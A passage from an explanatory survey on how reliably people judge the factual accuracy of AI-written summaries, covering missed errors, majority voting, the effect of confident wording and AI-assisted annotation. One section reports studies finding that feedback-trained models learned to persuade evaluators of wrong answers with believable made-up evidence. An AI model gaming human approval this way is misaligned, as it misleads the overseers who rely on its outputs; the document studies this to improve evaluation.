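The group with by far the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.85, found the fewest errors, so high agreement clearly didn't show that the labels were complete. This doesn't mean that disagreement is a good sign, because the freelancers in the first protocol judged sentences, while the other two groups judged whole summaries.

The researchers found 19 unfaithful summaries that the first freelancers had passed, but missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. Both groups caught another 24. The ecologists' method gives an estimate of about 63 unfaithful summaries in total (35 × 43 / 24), close to the 60 in the merged labels. The true number could be higher if people tend to overlook the same errors.

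GPT-4's suggestions helped freelancers find the most errors, but also led them to accept some that weren't there. In one story, a woman named Hope lives under a curse. GPT-4 flagged a summary for calling Hope a victim of the curse, and its explanation was that the curse was aimed at her father. The freelancers accepted this, although Hope says in the story that the curse condemned her "to this life".

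All three protocols caught errors about the main events, such as a summary in which a boy agrees to go to rehab when he stays silent in the story. Errors in small details were harder to find. In one story, a man turns the main character down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to one man. Only the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions noticed this error.

Errors may also be getting harder to notice as models improve. In the first freelancers' labels, all three people caught 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries from the older models but only 5 of the 20 from the newer ones. But the newer models summarised different, longer stories, which may explain some of the change.

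Incomplete labels also distort comparisons between people and software. Subbiah and colleagues tested a checker that splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4 verify each one. Against the first freelancers' labels, the checker seemed about as good as an expert. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) was 67%, and the researchers' was 69%. Against the merged labels, the checker fell to 65% and the researchers rose to 86%, though this comparison favours the researchers because the merged labels include every error they found.

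### Errors hidden by the counting rule

The freelancers had to reject the same sentence for a summary to fail. With this rule, a summary can pass even if every annotator found something wrong with it:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Unsupported | Supported | Supported | Unfaithful |
| Annotator 2 | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Unfaithful |
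| Annotator 3 | Supported | Supported | Unsupported | Unfaithful |
| Majority | Supported | Supported | Supported | Unfaithful |

If each annotator notices an error in a different sentence, they all vote to fail the summary as a whole, but no sentence gets a majority of error votes. Since the freelancers' kappa was so high, this can't have happened often in their data. It is more likely when errors are subtle.

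Some widely used labels also depend on majority votes. In QAGS-C, a collection of news summaries, three annotators judged each sentence, and a summary counts as unfaithful if a majority rejected any of its sentences. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers rechecked the 41 summaries on which the label and two AI models did not all agree. After the recheck, the share of summaries labelled unfaithful rose from 51.9% to 56.2%.

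In SummEval, a summary usually counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5. A recheck of 100 of the 242 disputed summaries raised the share with errors from 18.4% to 20.5%. So the experts had missed some errors, even though any one of them could fail a summary.

These increases may be too large, because the two researchers saw the models' explanations before deciding. They agreed with the models on 15 of the 21 QAGS-C summaries and 55 of the 63 SummEval summaries for which both models had contradicted the original label. Some of the explanations may have been as misleading as GPT-4's argument about the curse.

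Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding both the original labels and the models' answers from the people who rechecked them. They sampled 160 texts from each of four collections and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in each were wrong. In the collection of summaries, 17% were wrong, although the original annotators had reached a kappa of about 0.70. Some labels in the four collections were too strict. In one case, annotators had rejected a statement that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016, although the source supported it.

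Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the labels that the models had contradicted, so they couldn't find mistakes that people and models shared. They also tested majority voting among the three Mechanical Turk workers who had judged each text. The majority answers matched the corrected labels barely better than random guesses.

### Judging a summary by its average sentence

Annotators can also notice an error and still call the summary faithful because the rest is accurate. This is a mistake under the usual definition, since one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes judging a whole text by its worst sentence as standard practice.

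Each sentence scores 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not. The strict rule takes the minimum of these scores, and the lenient rule takes their average. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence therefore scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the lenient one. The same rules apply to claims within a sentence. Summary A of the Harwick story makes five claims, and only the £4.2 million figure is wrong, so its minimum is 0 and its average is 0.8.

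In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested which rule better matches existing labels for whole summaries. People had not judged the individual sentences in a comparable way, so five AI models scored them instead. For each model, the researchers correlated the minimum and the average of each summary's sentence scores with the existing labels. If people apply the strict rule and the models judge sentences well, the minimum should correlate better.

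The researchers then looked for summaries that had a faithful label but contained a sentence that all five models rejected. One of them checked up to 25 of these per collection against the source, without seeing the labels or the models' answers. In the table, the correlations are for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models:

| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with average | Models for which the average did better | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
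|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

In total, the check confirmed 61 of 78 rejected sentences, so some summaries labeled faithful contain real errors. The evidence that annotators average is weaker, because the result was mixed on two of the collections and the two with a clear result have other problems.

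HaluEval assumes that the reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail are faithful and pairs them with false versions written by ChatGPT. Nobody judged whether the references were faithful, and some contain links and teasers for other articles, which the source doesn't support. Because no annotators chose the labels, the labels can't show how annotators judge summaries.

AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions rather than summaries. In a sample of its sentences, 54% were fragments or too unclear to judge. Zhang, Feng and Zhou also tested an unreasonable rule that counts a whole text as faithful if even one sentence is supported. For two of the five models, this rule matched the labels better than averaging did, so something other than averaging must be affecting the results.

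The method also depends on how accurate the AI judges are. A single false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the average only slightly. Frequent mistakes by the judges would therefore favour the average even if people applied the strict rule perfectly. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how many mistakes the test can tolerate, and estimated each model's error rate from 25 summaries per collection. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimates ranged from 12% to 16%, below the limit of 17.5%, but the confidence intervals for all five models extend above it.

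Annotators may be averaging across sentences even if their labels correlate about equally with a summary's average sentence score and its minimum. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, 60% of the labels followed a lenient rule that passed any summary with at least half of its sentences supported. Even with a perfect judge scoring the sentences, the average score's correlation with the labels was only 0.03 higher than the minimum score's.

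The test also cannot distinguish annotators who forgive an error from those who miss it, because both call the summary faithful. For many of the labels in these collections, however, annotators marked individual errors and the collections' creators then applied the strict rule. In those cases, an error in a summary labeled faithful is more likely to have been missed.

People can also miss errors within a single sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated the test on two collections of human-labelled sentences, using a model to split each sentence into smaller claims. The average did better than the minimum for all five models on both collections. A manual check of 20 sentences labelled faithful confirmed nine errors. In one, the source said that "the ayes have it", but the summary reported unanimous support. Another sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, an error similar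 to the £4.2 million one.

Averaging should do less harm in a pairwise comparison than in a yes-or-no judgement. An annotator who notices the wrong repair bill and averages would score summary A 0.8 and summary B 1, and still choose B. But the annotator may instead decide that both summaries are basically accurate and answer "tie".

### A model of missed errors

A simple model shows how missed errors affect a vote between two summaries. Suppose that one summary contains an error and the other doesn't, so the accurate one should win. Each annotator notices the error with probability *d* and then chooses the accurate summary. An annotator who misses the error chooses the accurate summary with probability *g*, for some other reason. The probability of a correct vote is therefore

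p = d + (1 − d)g

If annotators who miss the error choose at random, *g* is 0.5 and *p* is always above 0.5. But *g* can be lower if the summary with the error is also more fluent or sounds more confident, like summary A of the Harwick story.

If *d* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.2, a vote is correct with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three is then right only 41% of the time, and a majority of five only 39%. Yet the probability that at least one of three annotators notices the error is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. In many cases, an annotator notices the error but is outvoted.

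Adding annotators helps only if *p* is above one half:

d + (1 − d)g > 0.5

d(1 − g) > 0.5 − g

d > (0.5 − g) / (1 − g)

The required value of *d* depends on what people do when they miss the error:

| Chance of choosing the accurate summary after missing the error (g) | Share of annotators who must notice the error (d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50% |
| 0.2 | more than 37.5% |
| 0.4 | more than 17% |
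| 0.5 | any share above zero |

If annotators can answer "tie", those who miss the error may do so instead of choosing the wrong summary. If they all do, and each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing the error (*d* = 0.3), the accurate summary gets at least two of three votes on only 22% of items, and the rest end in ties. The vote share is then a better guide than the majority, because the accurate summary gets 65% of the votes on average (0.3 + 0.7/2) when each tie counts as half a vote. But if annotators have to choose, and those who miss the error pick the accurate summary 20% of the time (*g* = 0.2), its average share is 44%, so averaging the votes wouldn't help either.

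The model is only an illustration, and its values of *d* and *g* are invented. It assumes that all annotators are equally attentive and that anyone who notices the error votes against the summary that contains it. Real errors also vary in how easy they are to notice.

Still, a *d* of 0.3 may not be too pessimistic for untrained workers. In Subbiah and colleagues' first trial, a summary failed if two or more of four Mechanical Turk workers rejected it. About 3 of the 96 summaries failed, although at least 60 were unfaithful. If each worker had independently rejected 10% of the unfaithful summaries, about 3 of the 60 would have failed. However, those workers saw one summary at a time, and an error may be easier to notice when two summaries with different figures appear side by side.

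### One serious error against two slight ones

When both summaries contain errors, annotators can disagree about which is better even if they notice every error. Suppose summary A says the Mill Road bridge will close for eleven months instead of eleven weeks. Summary B gets this right, but calls the bridge the Mill Lane bridge and says 9,500 vehicles cross it each day instead of 9,000. An annotator who counts errors would choose A, while one who thinks about the consequences for drivers would choose B.

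The wording of the question may favour one of these answers. Annotators asked "Which summary makes fewer claims that the source contradicts?" have to count those claims, so A should win. If the question is "Which summary is more accurate?", they must decide how much each error matters, and a majority vote then partly measures which view is more common on the panel.

Missed errors make the result even harder to interpret. Suppose that annotators notice A's error about the length of the closure half the time and each of B's two slight errors 30% of the time, independently. They then notice at least one of B's errors with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%. About a quarter of annotators would find fault only with A, and about a quarter only with B.

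The doctors in Wallace and colleagues' study had a similar problem with omissions. Their most common disagreement was over reviews that found little reliable evidence for a treatment but cautiously suggested it might help. If a summary reported only the lack of evidence, one could argue that it matched the review perfectly or that it left out the one finding that might matter to a patient. When the researcher re-examined the largest disagreements, most turned out to be reasonable differences of opinion.

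## How confident and fluent wording affects judgements of fact

Annotators may be less likely to notice a factual error when the summary sounds confident. Summary A of the Harwick story gives the wrong repair bill as confidently as it gives the closing date. More annotators might have looked up the figure if the wording had been "may cost around £4.2 million".

### How an overall impression affects specific answers

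*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines how people judge text from language models. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. In the first experiment, Prolific workers judged 900 outputs from four models and from human references. One group marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error, and another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Workers saw two outputs at a time but judged each separately, so the results may not carry over fully to pairwise choices.

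Two of the ten error types concern facts. "Inconsistency" meant misrepresenting the request, which for a summary includes the article, so workers had to compare the summary with its source. For "Factuality", they were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google to check whether claims were true in the real world.

Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was lowest for factuality (0.64) and highest for refusals to answer (0.94). AC1 is less sensitive than kappa to rare errors. Refusals are easy to see, while checking facts takes work. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and both kinds of factual error had much less effect. The people giving overall scores may have missed the factual errors or cared little about them.

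As an attention check, the experiment also showed some workers an output that the same model had written for a different request, such as a summary of another article. They rated these misplaced outputs below the output shown beside them over 97% of the time. They also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than outputs that matched the request, although the mismatch should have lowered only their marks for relevance.

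Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something influences judgements of its particular qualities. The marks for self-contradiction are clearer evidence of it than the marks for factual accuracy. Workers who couldn't confirm the facts of an unfamiliar story might have called them false out of doubt, but they could judge whether a text contradicts itself without relying on the request. Marks for repetition and refusal did not change.

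### Missed errors in confident text

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that changed the models' tone. Some outputs were authoritative and persuasive, others cautious and uncertain, and others used simple or complex language. Workers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs for each type of error. These are the shares of outputs with errors, leaving out refusals:

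| Tone | Wrong about the world: workers | Wrong about the world: researchers | Misrepresents the request: workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the workers found fewer. The workers found errors about the world at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious text, but at only 9% in assertive text. Complex language had no such effect. The workers found each kind of factual error at between 20% and 25% of the researchers' rate, whether the language was simple or complex.

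The researchers' percentages come from small samples. Dividing 300 outputs among five tones gives about 60 for each, so 24.6% probably means 14 outputs out of 57. The difference between cautious and assertive text is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between assertive text and text with no special instruction could easily be. The researchers marked outputs themselves, knowing what they were testing, and admit that their marks are not strictly unbiased. All the models date from 2023.

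Workers also missed more repetition in assertive text, although spotting repetition needs no fact-checking. They marked 1.2% of assertive outputs as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For outputs written with no instruction about tone, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. The numbers are small again, but they suggest that confident prose makes people read less critically in general.

### Planted errors in pairwise choices

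For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, some with planted factual errors, some with language mistakes and some at half the length. They corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. In 5,280 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders, 377 Mechanical Turk workers chose the better of two answers or a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of these comparisons.

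Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If one answer's rating is D points above another's, its expected share of the votes, counting a tie as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Some of the ratings were:

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
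| Accurate, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Accurate, half the length | 970 | 1029 |

By the formula, an answer with several major errors would get 58% of the crowd's votes against a short, accurate one, but 31% of the experts' votes. The answer with errors would get 51% of the crowd's votes and 22% of the experts' votes against an accurate answer with bad grammar.

Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowd workers who voted for such answers had probably skimmed them, so inattention explains part of the result. The annotators also had no source text to check, and their instructions for judging mentioned the level of detail, which favours longer answers.

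Asking crowd workers about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately did not help them judge accuracy much. On accuracy alone, they rated full-length answers with several minor errors higher (1036) than short answers with no errors (963). The experts rated the two about equally, at 1044 and 1040, so length seems to have influenced them too.

Factual errors may also have lowered the experts' ratings of language, a halo effect in the opposite direction. The experts rated the language of well-written answers with major factual errors at 1010, close to the 992 they gave accurate answers with grammatical errors and well below the 1109 for answers with neither fault. Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so this gap could be due to chance.

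Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how often people miss factual errors when style gives them no hint. They took 100 pairs of answers from a single model, each answer five to eight sentences long. In one answer of each pair they planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates, and they tried to leave everything else, including the style, unchanged. Three annotators called 18% of the pairs ties on average, and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of their other choices.

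Overall, about 63% of the votes were right, 19% were wrong and 18% were ties. If annotators who missed the errors were as likely to pick the right answer as the wrong one, about 19% of the votes were right by chance. That leaves about 44% from annotators who had noticed an error.

### Tests from 2026

People still find it hard to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect answers at 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their trust fell by 1.42 points once they learned that an answer was wrong, so they cared about accuracy even though they had mostly failed to detect the errors.

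A model's confident tone is only weak evidence that its answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but when the researchers used hedging to sort wrong answers from right ones, it scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

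Adding hedges can make readers more careful. For *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI model's moves in a puzzle after reading its message about each move. Hedged messages helped participants tell right moves from wrong ones, although participants also accepted fewer correct moves (74% compared with 79%). In another condition, hedging whenever a measure of the model's uncertainty passed a threshold did not bring the same improvement. Hedges probably help only if they accompany the model's mistakes.

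Hedging is also part of a summary's content. If engineers had told the Harwick reporter that the bridge might close, changing "might" to "will" in the summary would introduce an error and make the sentence sound more certain.

Confident wording also influences AI judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), rewriting one of two candidate texts in a more confident tone shifted their verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt. One alternative prompt cut the shift to between 0 and 2 points, and another raised it to between 8 and 14.

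### Evidence that people can separate the criteria

Some annotators can distinguish fluency from meaning. In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020), people judged sentences that programs had generated from diagrams of their meaning. They scored fluency separately from adequacy, which is how well the sentence expresses the intended meaning. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68 in a pilot, and the paper concludes that annotators could largely tell fluency and adequacy apart.

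The correlation of 0.68 can't show whether fluency biases judgements of adequacy, though. It could come from a halo effect, or from careful annotators judging sentences whose fluency and adequacy are actually related, since an incomprehensible sentence fails on both. Hosking and colleagues' misplaced outputs are better evidence because the researchers changed one quality and checked whether judgements of the others changed.

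*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) had annotators score fluency before they saw the reference text. They then scored how much of the reference's meaning the output contained, with a reminder that this was "not a question of fluency". This order keeps errors of meaning from lowering the fluency score, but it doesn't prevent fluency from influencing the meaning score, since annotators have already formed an opinion of the writing by then.

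The strongest evidence against a halo effect comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, where the best models won on coherence and human writers won on faithfulness. If a pleasant style had determined every answer, the same summaries would have won on both. The workers in that study had passed a strict test, and Hosking and colleagues also expect that trained annotators with precise instructions and examples would do better than theirs did. The effect therefore seems to depend on who the annotators are and how much time they spend on the source. But the split between coherence and faithfulness shows only that the effect was not overwhelming, because the human summaries might have won on faithfulness by more if the models had written less smoothly.

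### Why shuffling and extra votes don't help

Shuffling the order of the summaries can spread the advantage of coming first evenly between the systems, but it doesn't offset the effect of a confident tone, which favours the same system wherever its summary appears. If a system always writes confidently, using many sources doesn't even out the bias either.

Extra votes can make matters worse. Suppose that two systems are equally accurate. Out of 100 pairs, only A's summary contains an error in 20, only B's does in another 20, and the rest have no errors. A writes confidently, so each annotator notices A's errors only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for B's. Anyone who notices nothing answers "tie". If annotators notice errors independently, the expected results on factuality are:

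| Annotators per item | Items A wins | Items B wins | A's share of decided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |

A appears to be the more accurate system, and its lead looks more convincing as the panel grows. Most of the people who notice A's errors are outvoted, while a majority notices B's errors half the time. Averaging the votes avoids this exaggeration, since A's vote share stays at 53% for any number of annotators, but it still gives A an unwarranted lead.

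The agreement coefficient doesn't reveal this bias, just as it doesn't reveal other errors that annotators share. A significance test can't detect it either, because the bias would be much the same in every repeat of the evaluation.

### What systems learn from biased preferences

In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68, so a system trained on people's preferences may learn to sound more confident. Llama 2, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence.

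*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Another wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to test. In three set-ups, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct hardly rose.

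People also accepted more of the wrong outputs. In the set-up that used general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, they approved 47% of wrong answers before the model's training and 70% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators used the full three minutes for passages both times and spent slightly longer on programs after the training, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more believable.

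Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. In more than 85% of cases, this was not enough to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was not given the passage. This left the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it could learn little besides how to persuade.

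Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference set-up with the full passages, a newer model and different prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two set-ups. The original pattern did not return even when they cut the passages again, so the newer model or the prompts must also have affected the results.

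In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend omitting the passages as a way to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Training a model this way is unrealistic if the developers can supply the text, but it closely resembles using preferences from an annotator who skips the source. The criticism also doesn't undermine the results from human evaluators, who approved more wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. It remains uncertain how often ordinary training produces such persuasive errors.

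*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found higher ratings alongside less reliable text. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction score. On political topics, vague wording became about 10% more common and unverified claims about 4% more common.

The same bias can affect both the training and the evaluation of a summarisation system. Annotators who favour smooth, confident prose supply the training preferences, and similar annotators then compare the trained system with its predecessor. They could judge the new system more factual even if it makes as many errors as before, because its errors have become harder to notice.

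## Ways to make factuality judgements more reliable

Annotators can easily approve a fluent, confidently worded summary without checking its details. Several methods make checking more thorough, but those that find the most errors usually take longer or produce more false alarms.

### Checking one claim at a time

Researchers can have annotators mark every claim in both summaries as supported or unsupported, instead of asking them which summary is more accurate. The summary with fewer unsupported claims then counts as the more factual one.

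Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested this approach on 120 long summaries of science-fiction stories and medical papers. They split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each clause, and a summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. Three annotators also rated each summary as a whole. The table shows how much the annotators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

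| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical papers, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but judging by clause made the scores more precise, partly because an average of 20 yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. Two annotators who each reject one clause out of 20 will both give a score of 95%, even if they reject different clauses, so researchers should also check whether annotators rejected the same ones.

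The benefit is probably smaller for short news summaries. Krishna and colleagues point out that an XSum summary has only two or three clauses, so judging them separately is almost the same as judging the whole summary.

Annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause. To reduce the work, each annotator could check a random half of the clauses. When Krishna and colleagues simulated this, the summaries stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full results), but the differences between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. Checking half the clauses is risky when errors are rare. If a summary has one error and three annotators each check a random half, the chance that none of them sees the faulty clause is one in eight.

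Highlighting the relevant source sentences did not improve annotators' accuracy in detecting planted errors. They were 93% accurate without highlights and 92% accurate with them, even when the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand. Hand-picked highlights cut the median time per clause from 116 to 60 seconds for the first five clauses. Annotators found highlights less useful for false claims, which often have no matching sentence in the source.

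Researchers also have to decide how to compare summaries of different lengths. If one summary has one error in five claims and another has two in twelve, the first has fewer errors but a higher error rate (20% against 17%). Counting errors is usually safer, because a system can lower its error rate by adding trivial but correct claims.

### Marking and explaining errors

Annotators can also mark the words that are wrong and explain why, which makes guessing harder and lets others check their judgements. But two people marking errors in the same text often choose different passages.

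Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short AI-written texts about the attractions of hotels. They had 124 Prolific workers mark passages that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the hotel's description, with two workers judging each of 496 texts. They measured overlap with F1, which would be 0.3 if each group marked ten passages and three matched. When any shared words counted as a match, F1 was 0.28 for hotels with short descriptions and about 0.34 for those with long ones. When a match also required the same error type, F1 fell to 0.11 and about 0.20.

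Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, although the researchers offered a bonus for passing. The overlap figures appear to include the workers who failed. Experts at the hotel-search company then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked true statements as errors when they couldn't quickly find the information in the description. The exercise cost almost £800.

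Careful annotators can also mark different words for the same error. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a summary that mentions "a record number of sales" when the source only says that sales passed 250,000. One person might mark "record" and another the whole phrase. They recommend describing each error in a sentence, for example that the source doesn't say the sales were a record. The description shows which part of a longer phrase is wrong.

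Written explanations need checking too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with an existing collection of human explanations of errors in summaries, but could use only 25% of the explanations unchanged. Another 48% mainly needed separating into individual errors, and the remaining 27% needed more difficult repairs because they were vague, incomplete or wrong. A form with separate boxes for the faulty words and the relevant source sentence would probably prevent some of these problems.

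People with suitable training can judge factuality much more reliably than the hotel study suggests. In *LongNovel* (2026), annotators who specialised in Chinese language and literature identified false sentences in summaries of novels and explained the errors. Their kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including wrong numbers. They discussed their disagreements and revised their answers, so these figures measure independent agreement only if the researchers calculated them before the discussions.

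### Collecting every reported error

Researchers can collect every error that any annotator reports instead of taking a majority vote. Nahum and colleagues call this "strict" aggregation, because a text fails if even one annotator rejects it. An expert can then review the reports and remove the false alarms.

Merging and reviewing annotators' error reports works well for errors that are easy to miss but easy to confirm. To find the wrong repair bill in summary A, an annotator has to compare every detail with the source. Once somebody has noted that the figure in the source is £2.4 million, an expert can confirm the error in seconds. Subbiah and colleagues raised their count of unfaithful summaries from 35 to 60 by this method.

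Suppose that each annotator independently notices the error in 30% of faulty summaries and wrongly reports one in 10% of accurate summaries:

| Rule | Faulty summaries that fail | Accurate summaries that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% |
| Any of three | 66% | 27% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 1% |
| Any of five | 83% | 41% |

If 20 out of 100 summaries are faulty, at least one of three annotators will flag about 13 of them, along with 22 accurate ones, so most of the flags would be false alarms without a review. If an expert judges all 35 correctly, the study will find 13 real errors and no false ones. A majority vote would find only four, plus two false alarms. With five annotators, the expert would review about 49 summaries and confirm 17 errors.

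The expert shouldn't know which system wrote a summary, and needs a third option for ambiguous claims, such as the "jumped in" example from Koupaee and colleagues. If the expert accepted every complaint about such claims, the strictest annotator would set the study's standard. Expert review also can't catch errors that nobody reported.

### Giving annotators AI help

AI models can suggest errors for annotators to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They had people list the flaws in summaries of long passages. Some of these people also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

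People who saw a model's criticisms of a summary listed about 50% more flaws, without taking much longer. When the summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, people found it 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the flaws reported with the criticisms valid, compared with 73% without, so the share of false alarms did not rise much. However, most of the criticisms were about missing content, and reports of inaccuracies rose only modestly. Saunders and colleagues had first tried asking people to compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

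To find errors that annotators had missed, Peisakhovsky and colleagues told a language model to list as many possible errors as it could, then checked its suggestions themselves. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. Two people independently checked 150 of the summaries, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. The researchers dropped 181 examples they couldn't decide on, so the remaining ones are probably easier to judge than ordinary summaries.

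The main danger is that annotators accept wrong suggestions. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, tried to prevent this when they built MSumBench, a collection of labelled summaries in English and Chinese. They had AI models argue about each sentence before people judged it:

1. One model, the Advocate, argues that the source supports the sentence and cites source sentences as evidence.
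2. Another, the Skeptic, argues that the source doesn't support it, also with evidence, and names the type of error.
3. A third, the Adjudicator, checks both arguments against the source and proposes a label.
4. Three Mechanical Turk workers read the arguments, the evidence and the proposed label, and each make their own decision.

To test the results, two experts relabelled 624 sentences each from MSumBench and UniSumEval, an earlier collection whose annotators had seen only one AI opinion. MSumBench's labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for UniSumEval's. In UniSumEval, 95% of the wrong labels matched the AI's suggestion. Min and colleagues conclude that annotators copied it, although difficult sentences could also have misled people and the AI in the same way.

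The debate may not explain all of the improvement of nearly 13 percentage points, because the two collections contain different summaries. A fairer test would show some annotators the debate and others a single opinion about the same sentences. The MSumBench workers could also have copied the Adjudicator's label. When Zhang, Feng and Zhou analysed two collections of sentence labels, including MSumBench, they found unsupported details in sentences that people had labelled faithful.

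More recent studies confirm that people accept wrong suggestions, though how often depends on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), by contrast, people reviewing legal filings caught most of the AI's mistakes, and with its help they did at least as well as the AI alone on most requirements.

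Annotators' attitudes toward AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more negative view of AI corrected more of its suggestions. They were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct labels.

Schroeder and colleagues found that AI suggestions made 410 annotators more confident but no faster. The model also scored better against labels that annotators had chosen with its help, with its F1 rising by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Testing an AI judge therefore requires human labels that the judge did not influence.

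*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) highlighted the quarter of the source sentences that most resembled the claim, but did not show annotators any AI verdicts by default. Annotators could consult AI models only on difficult cases, and had to consult at least three before making their own decision. Annotators could instead answer first, then see the AI's suggestions and revise. This takes longer, but comparing the original and revised answers shows how much the AI influenced them.

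### Letting AI judges decide factuality

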